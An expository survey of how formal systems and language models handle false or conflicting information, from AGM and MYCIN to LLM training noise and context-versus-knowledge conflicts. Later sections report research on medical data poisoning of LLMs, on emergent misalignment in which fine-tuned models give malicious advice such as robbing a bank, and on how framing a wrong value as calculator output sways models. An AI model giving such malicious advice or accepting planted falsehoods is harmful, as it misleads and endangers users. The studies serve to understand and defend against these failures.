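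Theories of belief revision are attempts to specify which belief a reasoner should give up. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. Roughly, it requires a reasoner to accept new information, stay consistent and give up no more than necessary. If the clerk's false record arrives last, the reasoner accepts it and discards the true one. If the nurse's note is also on file, the reasoner must also discard either the note or the rule that such a reaction counts as an allergy. Somebody therefore has to rank statements by how firmly the clinic should hold them. The requirement to always accept new information is also hard to defend for data entry, and some later theories drop it.

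The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper objection, based on the paradox of the preface. A careful author believes every claim in her book, but also believes that a book of that length must contain a mistake. These beliefs are reasonable but jointly inconsistent. The clinic's manager likewise has good reason to trust each of 50,000 records and even better reason to think that some are wrong. AGM can't represent this because it relies on classical logic, but probability can. If each record is 99% likely to be right, the expected number of errors is 500, so trusting each record is consistent with expecting some to be wrong.

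### Certainty factors in MYCIN

MYCIN, the medical program from the 1970s, attached a certainty factor to most of its rules. This is a number from −1, for certainly false, to 1, for certainly true. When two rules bear on the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the later version of the program combined them as

X + Y(1 − X) if both are positive,

(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)) if they have opposite signs.

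Suppose Ana's "allergic" record has a factor of 0.8 and the other record, which counts against an allergy, has a factor of −0.5. The combined factor is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. MYCIN generally ignored conclusions at or below 0.2, so the rule against amoxicillin would still apply, but its conclusion would be less certain. If both records were certain, at 1 and −1, the formula would give 0/0, so a contradiction between certain statements is as much of a problem here as in classical logic.

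*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, explains why the team changed the formula for opposing evidence. The original formula subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine rules in favour could bring the supporting total to 0.999. A single contrary rule at 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just below the threshold, so MYCIN dropped the conclusion even though it used numerical weights throughout. The new formula gives more than 0.99 for the same evidence.

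The formula also treats each rule as separate evidence. Ten weak rules at 0.3 each combine to 0.97, which is far too high if they all reflect the same observation.

The weights in MYCIN's rules came from doctors' judgement, so in 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper used ten meningitis cases to test whether the weights had to be accurate. MYCIN stored them on a scale with 1,000 steps from 0 to 1. Clancey and Cooper rounded every rule's weight to a coarser scale, then compared the program's list of suspected organisms and recommended therapy with the original results.

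| Steps in the coarser scale | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different therapy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Apart from 1, which means certainty, the most common factors in MYCIN's rules were 0.8 and 0.2. The two-step scale rounds these to 1 and 0, which makes strong suggestions certain and deletes weak ones. Even so, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment.

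The explanation is partly medical, since one drug often works against many organisms and a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right prescription. MYCIN's chains of inference were also short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so errors had little chance to build up. However, the test covered only ten cases and changed only how strongly the rules counted, so every rule still linked the right findings to the right organisms. Clancey had also warned in 1976 that values below 0.2 needed more care than larger ones, because several small factors together could decide whether a conclusion crossed the threshold.

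### Bayesian networks with noisy numbers

A Bayesian network, or belief network, uses probabilities instead of certainty factors. Each uncertain fact is a node, with a probability that depends on the nodes that directly influence it. For Ana, one node represents her allergy, and two others represent what the records would show depending on whether she has the allergy.

Suppose one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin, so the odds of an allergy are 1 to 9. The "allergic" record comes from a source that is right 99% of the time, so it multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.01, or 99. The "not allergic" record comes from a source that is right 90% of the time, so it divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds become 11 to 9, or a probability of 55%. If the two sources were equally reliable, the records would cancel out and leave the original 10%.

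A clinic shouldn't give amoxicillin at either probability. The network supplies only the probability, but the decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Critics doubted that experts could provide all these numbers accurately enough. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested this on networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. A companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996), describes the main experiment. The researchers took three parts of a larger medical network, with two, three and four diseases and 42, 146 and 245 nodes respectively. They simulated patients and measured the average probability that each network assigned to the truth, meaning that a disease was present in patients who had it and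 absent in the rest.

They then added random noise to the base-10 logarithm of the odds, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. At the lowest setting, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They added noise separately to three types of number: the chance that a disease causes a finding, the chance that a finding has some other cause, and how common each disease is. They made ten noisy versions for each combination of network, noise level and type of number. Including the three original networks, there were 273 networks and 291,200 runs.

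With no noise and all test results available, the networks assigned an average probability of 0.978 to the correct diagnosis. More noise consistently lowered performance, but Henrion and colleagues call the loss surprisingly small for such large errors. Noise in the links from diseases to findings lowered performance most, mainly by making the networks miss diseases that were present. Pradhan and colleagues also replaced four grades of severity with "present" or "absent", which had no significant effect. Performance fell modestly when patients had diseases outside the network.

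Henrion and colleagues explain that some of this robustness comes from their scoring method. In a group of patients of whom 70% have a disease, one program might give each patient a probability of 0.7, while another gives 1.0 to a random half and 0.4 to the other half. Both assign an average probability of 0.58 to the truth, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But the second program is certain that half the patients have the disease, and 30% of those patients are healthy. The average doesn't show that this program makes a confident false diagnosis in 15% of all cases.

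The test patients also came from the larger network itself, so its links between diseases and findings were correct by construction. The experiments are therefore much more informative about wrong numbers than about wrong links. Henrion and colleagues conclude that getting the links right matters more than precise probabilities. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argue that comparisons between types of number may hold only at lower noise levels. The main experiment used only standard deviations of 1 or more, at which the noise pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1.

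Exact calculation can also be slow. *An Implementation of a Method for Computing the Uncertainty in Inferred Probabilities* reports Cooper's 1990 proof that inference in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every network. The liver researchers tested parts of the medical network because the full 365-node network was too large for the available algorithms.

### Weighted formulas in Markov logic

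Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in a 2006 paper, keeps the formulas of ordinary logic and gives each one a weight. A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to every statement. The probability of a world x is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x)),

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which that formula is true in x, and Z makes the probabilities of all worlds add up to 1. A world that breaks a formula becomes less probable instead of impossible.

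If the formula "Ana is allergic" has a weight of 2.0 and "Ana is not allergic" has a weight of 0.5, the world where she is allergic satisfies only the first formula and scores e²·⁰, or 7.39. The world where she is not allergic satisfies only the second and scores e⁰·⁵, or 1.65. Z is the sum of the two scores, 9.04, so the probability that Ana is allergic is 7.39/9.04, or about 0.82. Only the difference between the weights matters here, so weights of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability.

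Adding Ben splits each world into two versions, one where he is allergic and one where he isn't. He appears in no formula, so the two versions are equally probable and his probability of being allergic is 0.5, with or without Ana's records. That figure reflects only a lack of information. Representing a population in which 10% are allergic would require adding a formula with a weight of about −2.2.

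If a set of formulas is consistent, the results approach those of classical logic as all the weights increase together. The system tolerates errors only because it allows each statement to be wrong. If Ana's two records had infinite weight, no world could satisfy both, and the calculation would have no result.

The weights are harder to interpret than they look. Adding the clinic's rule that an allergic patient must not receive amoxicillin, with a weight of 3, lowers the probability that Ana is allergic from 0.82 to 0.70, even though nothing new has been learned about her. The rule holds automatically in any world where she isn't allergic, so it favours those worlds. Adding the opposite rule, that staff may give amoxicillin to a patient who isn't allergic, at the same weight restores 0.82. An expert who sets weights one at a time could easily miss such effects, which is one reason to have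 a program learn them together from example data. Twenty yes-or-no statements already produce about a million worlds, so large applications usually rely on approximations rather than exact calculation.

### Adding a language model as a second source

None of these methods can detect a false statement that conflicts with nothing else in the file. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by connecting a language model to a logic related to Belnap's. For each basic statement, its program separately asks the model whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The two replies give the same four possibilities as Belnap's marks.

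One test of the program used a small collection of medication facts, with 28 rules and 200 statements about particular drugs. Some rules were deliberately false, such as one that classed benzodiazepines as non-addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and checked them with GPT-4o. It found 92 contradictions between the rules and GPT-4o's knowledge, including contradictions for all 25 opioids that the rules had classed as non-addictive. The contradictions did not spread, and the program could still use its other conclusions. A consistency check on the collection alone would have missed these errors, because each contradiction depended on a refutation from GPT-4o.

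Calls to the model took up nearly all the running time. The first round of logical inference took 0.006 seconds, while checking its results required 4,272 calls and took almost eight minutes.

Asking both questions also leaves many statements undecided. In a separate test on 800 question-and-answer pairs, six models from 2024 and 2025 gave a definite verdict on only about 54%. In most of the other cases, the model both verified and refuted the statement. On the pairs with a definite verdict, the average macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to true and false answers, was about 0.06 higher than when the models had to judge every pair true or false. Some of that gain may come from skipping the harder questions.

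Allen and colleagues prove that adding the model preserves the logic's guarantees, but those guarantees cover only the reasoning, not the model's verdicts. If the model wrongly confirms a false rule's conclusion, the program treats that conclusion like any other false fact. The method also works only for public knowledge. Because many texts discuss opioids, a model can reject the claim that they are harmless. It has no such basis for rejecting a record that wrongly clears Ana, unless someone also gives it a document about her, such as the nurse's note.

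## False and conflicting statements in training data

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where mistakes and contradictions are common. In classical logic, a theory that contains one contradiction entails every statement, but language models trained on many contradictions still answer most factual questions correctly.

### One fact, 95 right statements and 5 wrong ones

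Amoxicillin is a penicillin. Suppose a training set contains 100 sentences that begin "Amoxicillin belongs to the class of". In 95 of them the next word is "penicillins", and in 5 it is "macrolides", a different class of antibiotic. For each word, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. If p is the probability of "penicillins" and 1 − p that of "macrolides", the average penalty is

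−0.95 ln p − 0.05 ln(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.95, where it equals 0.199. A more confident model with p = 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.240, because it gives the five wrong sentences a lower probability. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text. One more wrong sentence would lower the best value of p only to 95/101, or 94.1%.

A program that always picks the most likely word will name the right class every time. One that picks words at random according to their probabilities will name the wrong class in one answer out of 20, and nothing in that answer will show that it is wrong.

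A classical reasoner counts a repeated premise once, so the 95 correct sentences carry no more weight than the 5 wrong ones. If its premises also state that no drug belongs to both classes, they contradict each other. When a language model is trained on these sentences, each one changes the model's parameters slightly to make that sentence more likely, and no step in training derives consequences from the contradiction. The parameter changes also affect other predictions that use the same parameters in a similar way, which might include the class of ampicillin but probably not the date of the French Revolution. Effects on unrelated facts are still possible because facts share parameters.

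Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, examined the internal processing of models that had learned contradictory facts. They invented 2,000 people and gave 1,000 of them two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as the person's university. They then further trained two copies of each of four existing language models, one on all the biographies and the other on only one biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain of their answer about this detail until about layer 40. After that, the copy trained without contradictions became almost completely certain, while the other became less certain as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern.

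The distribution of errors matters as much as their number. The table compares three versions of the amoxicillin sentences, assuming the model matches their frequencies exactly.

| The 100 sentences | Most likely answer | Chance of a right answer if the program picks at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95 right, 5 with the same error | Right | 95% |
| 40 right, 60 with the same error | Wrong | 40% |
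| 40 right, 60 split evenly among six errors | Right, at 40% against 10% for each error | 40% |

If the errors are spread evenly over k wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common as long as its share is above 1/(k + 1). If the errors all give the same wrong answer, the right answer needs a share above one half.

### Label noise in image classifiers

Researchers first studied this effect at length in image classifiers, where the errors are wrong labels on the training images. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 100 random labels added for each correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so an image of a seven had about 11 labels of "7" and 10 of each other digit. The best network still classified 91% of new images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs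 in ten categories, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

Random labels shift the parameters in different directions, and these shifts roughly cancel out, leaving the small but consistent effect of the correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues also tested 20 noisy labels for each correct one, with the noise biased towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, as expected from the frequency argument.

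Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. With K classes, evenly spread errors and enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the share of wrong labels in the hardest digit test, which was about 89%. For yes-or-no questions the limit is only 50%, because each question has only one wrong answer.

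Tolerating a higher proportion of wrong labels requires more correct ones. The digit network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for every correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. This tolerance also depends on the examples sharing a pattern. Thousands of correctly labelled sevens can outweigh the errors on any one image of a seven, but a model can't use a shared pattern to correct errors about an isolated fact, such as an obscure person's birthday.

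### Useless text and marked sources

Junk in the training data can make a model learn isolated facts less well, even when the junk doesn't contradict them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model had stored. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text was junk, consisting of biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people. Few of these people appeared often enough for a model to learn anything about them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, as it had without the junk, but the useful knowledge the model stored fell by as much as a factor of 20. The shortfall shrank to a factor of 3 when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and to a factor of 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times.

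None of the junk was relevant to the useful facts. Adding such distractors to a classical logical system can't remove any of its conclusions, but in a language model they take up limited storage and training time. When the junk described only 1,000 people over and over, the model stored as much useful knowledge as before.

Marking the useful texts also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special symbol at the start of each one, the loss in stored knowledge at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it had after 100 exposures without junk. They did not tell the model what the symbol meant. They suggest that developers could get the same benefit by adding a web address such as wikipedia.org to the start of each page.

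Their experiment concerned useless text, but source markers might also help with false text. If all five "macrolides" sentences came from forum posts, a model could learn to predict that error in forum posts and almost never in a textbook. Style may be a similar cue. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on conflicting statements favoured the version in formal text with fewer spelling errors. This preference helps when careful writers are also better informed, but does harm when the mistake is in a well-edited textbook.

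### Whether training favours true statements

A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would give half its probability to wrong answers if half the texts were wrong. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favor correct answers more than this. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

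The usual test compares the right answer with one wrong answer, which overstates a model's preference for truth. A small model can't memorise which error went with which problem, so it spreads the half of its probability that goes to wrong answers over a dozen or so possible errors. The right answer is then much more probable than any one of them, even if the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov instead compared the probability of the right answer with the total probability of all the possible errors, so that a model with no preference scores 50%.

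In a model with 86 million parameters, the right answer received 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random. On the usual test, the same model favoured the right answer in 87% of comparisons. When one consistent false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the right answer received 48.8%, or 49.3% after a correction for length, so the model had effectively no preference. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the right answer received about 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with a consistent rule. Smaller models showed no preference on this set of problems, although the measure is biased against them.

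Whether errors were random or consistent had a larger effect on the answers the models actually produced. When the program always chose the most likely continuation, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with consistent errors. Part of this gap can be explained without any preference for truth. With random errors, the half of the probability that goes to wrong answers is split among several of them, so the right answer can be the most likely one even with less than half.

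A natural explanation is that one rule covers every correct answer, while a model has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule is as easy to compress as the true one. In the first version of his paper, Krestnikov argued that models therefore favour whatever is easier to compress, but he has since withdrawn the experiments that seemed to show this. False rules that required more memory did not lose any more probability. He also has no explanation for why one consistent rule behaved unlike the others. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and the right answer kept 55.6% of the probability.

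These models are tiny by current standards, and mathematics is unusual in having one rule behind many answers. However, Krestnikov found a similar result for consistent errors in Wikipedia text. Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half the training paragraphs, and the models did not favour the true version. Consistent errors are also common in ordinary text, because people copy from one another and a popular myth has the same content wherever it appears. Krestnikov cites TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, on which language models repeated them.

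### Small amounts of medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found harm from a much smaller share of false text. They replaced 0.001% of the training text in The Pile, a widely used public dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to spread medical errors, but scored as well as uncorrupted models on the standard medical tests. A developer who relied on those scores would not have noticed the problem.

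The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful responses. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the first is an increase and the second is a share of answers, but neither shows how often an uncorrupted model makes the same errors.

An effect of several per cent from 0.001% of the text is less at odds with graceful degradation than it looks, because most of the remaining text has no bearing on medicine. According to TechSpot, the 60 medical topics in the study appeared in about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile, or 0.075% per topic on average. If all the false text concerned one topic of average size, it would make up roughly 1.3% of the text on that topic. Frequency matching predicts an effect of about that order of magnitude.

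Frequency matching explains another detail in TechSpot's report less well. In the experiments that targeted particular topics, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false text did not cover.

Alber and colleagues planted their errors deliberately, but accidental errors could work the same way, because the medical literature still contains treatments that later evidence has overturned. Their remedy was a program that compares the model's statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, and flags those that don't match. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about one flag in five was a false alarm. Like the formal systems described earlier, the program depends on its database being correct.

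### Narrow flaws with broad effects

The clearest cases of damage spreading beyond the subject of the faulty data come from fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained model further on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

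*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. No fact about cars implies anything about robbing banks, so this is neither logical explosion nor a small shift in the probability of one statement.

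Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many kinds of character a model learns to imitate during its original training, including ones who give terrible advice. Fine-tuning can fit thousands of bad answers by strengthening such a character, which would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as money and crime. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

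The effect also depended on how much of the data was wrong. With 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect, but for code it took 75%. Below those levels the test could show no misalignment, even though the internal pattern had already strengthened with 5% bad data, so a developer who checked only the answers would see no gradual warning. Only about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the misaligned answers of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that answers change much more on some questions than on others.

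Bad medical advice is harmful in itself, so these results might not apply to ordinary factual mistakes. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) therefore used wrong answers with no harmful content in *Knowingly Wrong*, covering mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each. With the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. Even then, the model preferred the true answers in multiple-choice mathematics questions. The researchers suspect that the misbehaviour comes from training a model to assert what it internally represents as false.

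Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which seems to conflict with that result. Their scoring may explain some of the difference, because it excluded absurd or satirical answers, which models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more often.

Small mistakes are thus much safer than gross ones in this kind of training, but a single false fact can cause misalignment if the model keeps representing the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 recent events whose real outcomes the model had already learned and trained it on a false outcome for each. One set of training answers only asserted the false outcome, while another described a world in which it had happened, with the consequences. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events but instilled the falsehood more deeply. A developer who tested only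 for bad behaviour would prefer the model trained on the second set, even though it is more thoroughly wrong about the fact.

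## How a language model weighs a false statement against what it knows

A claim from a user, a web page or a calculator can contradict a language model's prior knowledge. This conflict can't arise in a solver, because its premises are all the information it has. Several research groups have tried to measure how a model combines the claims in its context with its prior knowledge.

### Slight errors and gross ones

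Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without help and then with a passage that contained the answer. In some versions of the passage, they changed the answer by varying amounts, multiplying doses and other figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving dates by up to 100 years. Altered names ranged from plausible to absurd, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

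One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It adopted the passage's figure when this was 30 or 45 mg, and kept its own when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Distance from its own answer doesn't fully explain these results, since 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is. On average, though, the models adopted a figure less often the further it was from their own answer. This tendency limits the size of the dose errors they accept, but they still accept plausible errors easily. It offers little protection on a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ana may have amoxicillin, because neither answer looks implausible.

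Models were also less likely to follow the passage when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, the chance that it followed the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

GPT-4o adopted the passage's wrong value 61% of the time when its own answer was right, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. (Another table in the paper gives GPT-4o a rate of about half that 61% under the same label, without explanation.) Models that ignored passages would also lose useful corrections, since all six models followed the passage in 79–90% of cases where their own answer was wrong and the passage was right.

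Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction. They compared the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the passage, adjusted each for its usual level, and kept the answer with the higher adjusted probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. These models are now old, and a trend line does not explain how a model combines confidence and evidence in a single answer.

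### A formula for the combination

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, proposed a formula. It uses log-odds, here the natural logarithm of the false value's probability divided by the truth's. Negative log-odds mean that the truth is ahead. After the model sees the false value,

log-odds after = (1 + a) × log-odds before + push.

The factor 1 + a, called the prior weight, is the share of the model's original preference that remains. The push is how much the evidence adds in favour of the value it contains.

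An ideal Bayesian reasoner has a prior weight of 1. The Bayesian network for Ana's allergy did too, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. When the prior weight is below 1, evidence both favours the new value and shrinks the model's existing preference.

Suppose a model initially gives the truth a probability of 0.90 and a false value 0.01. The log-odds of the false value against the truth are ln(0.01/0.90), or about −4.5. Multiplying by a prior weight of 0.4 gives −1.8, and adding a push of 3 gives 1.2. Counting only these two answers, the false value then has about 77% of the probability. With a prior weight of 1, the same push raises the log-odds only to −1.5, and the false value has about 18%. The table gives this share for other pushes.

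| Push | Prior weight 0.4 | Prior weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14% | 1% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% |
| 7 | 99% | 92% |

A program that always picks the most likely answer switches answers abruptly when the log-odds cross zero. In this example, that happens at a push of 1.8 for the first model and 4.5 for the second. Models in the experiments showed the same jump, giving the false value in 78–100% of trials when its probability was above one half and in 2–7% when it was below.

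### What the measurements found

Measuring the prior weight requires access to a model's probabilities, so Kawada and Kellis used open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Their largest had 70 billion parameters, and none is among the strongest models in use today. The main test used arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The researchers recorded the probabilities a model assigned to various wrong answers. They then showed the model one of those answers, either as a tool's output or in a sentence from the user, and recorded the probabilities again. Plotting the later probabilities against the earlier ones for each problem gave a nearly straight line, whose slope is the prior weight.

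All nine models in this test had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so all discounted their prior knowledge. The range was 0.13 to 0.69 in word problems, logic puzzles and physics.

Typical pushes were between 7 and 36, far above the 3 in the example. Even a push of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100. The prior weight still matters, because wrong answers in arithmetic usually start with a tiny probability. The average probability of a near miss, taken on a logarithmic scale, ranged from about one in 4,000 to one in 7 million, depending on the model. If a false value starts at one in a million and the truth at 0.90, a model with a prior weight of 0.4 switches to the false value at a push of 5.5, while an ideal Bayesian needs a push of 13.7.

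A large push can be rational. Suppose a calculator is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong values. Each wrong value is then so unlikely to appear that the correct push is ln 9 + ln 1,000, or 9.1. Even an ideal reasoner would accept a false value when this calculator failed. A push of 36 is harder to justify, because with the same 1,000 wrong values, the calculator would have to make fewer than one error in a trillion uses.

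The discounting also depended on who supplied the new value. The weight on a model's original preference was 0.30 to 0.85 when the value came from a user and 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool, and it was lower for the tool in every model. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B kept 60% of its original preference against a user's sentence and none of it against a tool's output. If a model is generally overconfident, shrinking its log-odds makes them more accurate, which might justify the discounting, but that correction should not depend on who supplies the new value.

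Tools also influenced every model more than users did, and merely mentioning a tool had some of the same effect. Models adopted a wrong value more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. Anyone who can write into the model's context can therefore make a wrong value more persuasive by attributing it to a calculator.

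### Errors the model would have made anyway

Models most often accepted false values that they were already inclined to produce. Kawada and Kellis had each model answer each problem 48 times without help and noted its most common wrong answer. They later showed the model either that answer or another wrong value about equally far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own wrong answer 65% of the time and the other value 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their own wrong answers 99% of the time and the other values 63–66% of the time.

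The formula explains most of this. On 77–96% of the problems used in this comparison, the model's typical error was already more probable than the truth. The log-odds therefore started out positive, and the evidence reinforced an existing mistake.

A false record about Ana can work in the same way. If one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin, a model that knows nothing about her would guess that she is not. If her record wrongly lists no allergy, it matches that guess, so the model's prior knowledge makes it more likely to accept the error. A test that inserts random errors will miss this danger, and so will having one model check another if both learned the same mistakes.

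A second message supporting the same value added less to the shift than the first, and exact repeats added almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total shift was 15.5 after one tool report and 14.9 after eight identical ones.

### When a wrong answer helps

Seeing a wrong value close to the right one helped models on problems they almost never solved alone, raising the share of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. It lowered accuracy from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved alone, and from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved alone.

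The improvement probably occurs because a near miss contains some true information, such as the rough size of the answer. Kawada and Kellis found that showing a model a value also made other nearby values more probable, often including the correct one. This helps a model that doesn't have the answer, but it can only reduce the accuracy of one that already does.

In eight of the nine models, consulting a source switched from helping to harming at a single point, where the model solved between 16% and 47% of similar problems unaided. No fixed level of trust in a source can therefore be best for every problem, but a simple rule may still lose little accuracy. With a source that was right 80% of the time, always consulting it lost at most 9.5 points of accuracy compared with consulting it only when it helped, while never consulting it lost 18–35 points.

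### Checking a value and using it

Having the model check the value first is a natural defence, but in the study, even a successful check guaranteed surprisingly little.

Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles made of many clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. It is hard to find an assignment of true and false values that satisfies every clause, but easy to check one. A solver rejects an assignment as soon as it finds a clause that the assignment violates. When the researchers supplied assignments that violated a clause and asked for a solution, each of the twelve models in this test returned the faulty assignment in 93–100% of trials.

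The researchers also asked the models to judge the same faulty assignments and let them write out their working. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of the assignments, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Qwen3-32B rejected all of them when asked to check them, but used all of them when asked for a solution.

One explanation is that the models didn't do the check while solving the puzzle. When they had to judge a whole assignment in a single word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance, so they probably needed to write out their working to reach a verdict. Results in physics and biology support this. Most models wrote almost no working there even when they had room for it, but Gemma-4-31B was an exception. When it had to answer at once, it adopted 93% of wrong values. When it had room for working, it adopted 45% in the third of its answers with the shortest working and 21% in the third with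 the longest. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the problems may differ, but it suggests that the gap depends heavily on how a model is set up to respond.

The gap also varied by subject. In genetics problems that required working out a family's genes, Gemma-4-31B used only 18% of the wrong answers it had rejected in a separate check.

### What happens inside the network

A language model processes text in layers, with an internal state at each layer for every word or number. Later positions can use information from earlier ones through connections called attention. Researchers can intervene by copying a state from one run into another, blocking attention to a particular number, or pushing a state in a chosen direction. Kawada and Kellis used all three methods to trace how a proposed value reaches the answer, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B and a few other small models.

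Showing the model a false value mainly raised that value in its ranking of possible next words, by about a thousandfold, while the correct value's rank barely changed. This was not simple copying, because Llama's acceptance of the false value fell from 86% to 33% when the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem.

For about the first 79% of layers in Llama and 81% in Qwen3-8B, copying in a state from another run affected the answer more at the position of the proposed value than at the answer's own position. In later layers, the reverse was true. Blocking attention to the proposed value in Llama's layers 20 to 28 returned the model's preference nearly to its level without the evidence, so the evidence had outweighed what the model knew without erasing it.

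Other interventions tested whether models use the information they have for checking an answer. In multiplication, a wrong last digit is enough to reject a proposed product. A simple classifier could read from the internal states of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whether the last digit was right, and it did slightly better on Llama. When the researchers pushed the states along the direction that encodes this information, Gemma's acceptance rate rose from 37% to 53%. Llama's hardly changed, so Llama was not using the information.

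The explanations Llama gave afterwards do not show what caused its answers. Before answering, it labelled the proposed value correct on 58 of 60 problems. An intervention then stopped it from giving that value as its answer, and when asked again, it labelled the value incorrect on all 60, so its stated verdict changed with its answer. The sample is small, and these findings may not apply to larger models that reason at length.

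### A threshold for ignoring tools

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, asked when a model should let a tool change its answer at all. In their account, a number λ between 0 and 1 represents the tool's authority. With log-odds now comparing the right answer with all the others,

log-odds after = (1 − λ) × log-odds before + λ × log-odds from the tool.

They prove that if a model's initial log-odds for the right answer are at least as high as the average log-odds it would get from the tool, the best value of λ, the weight given to the tool, is zero. The expected penalty for wrong answers then rises as soon as λ exceeds zero and never falls as λ grows. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the tool's evidence always supports it at 75%, weighting the two equally lowers the probability to 84%.

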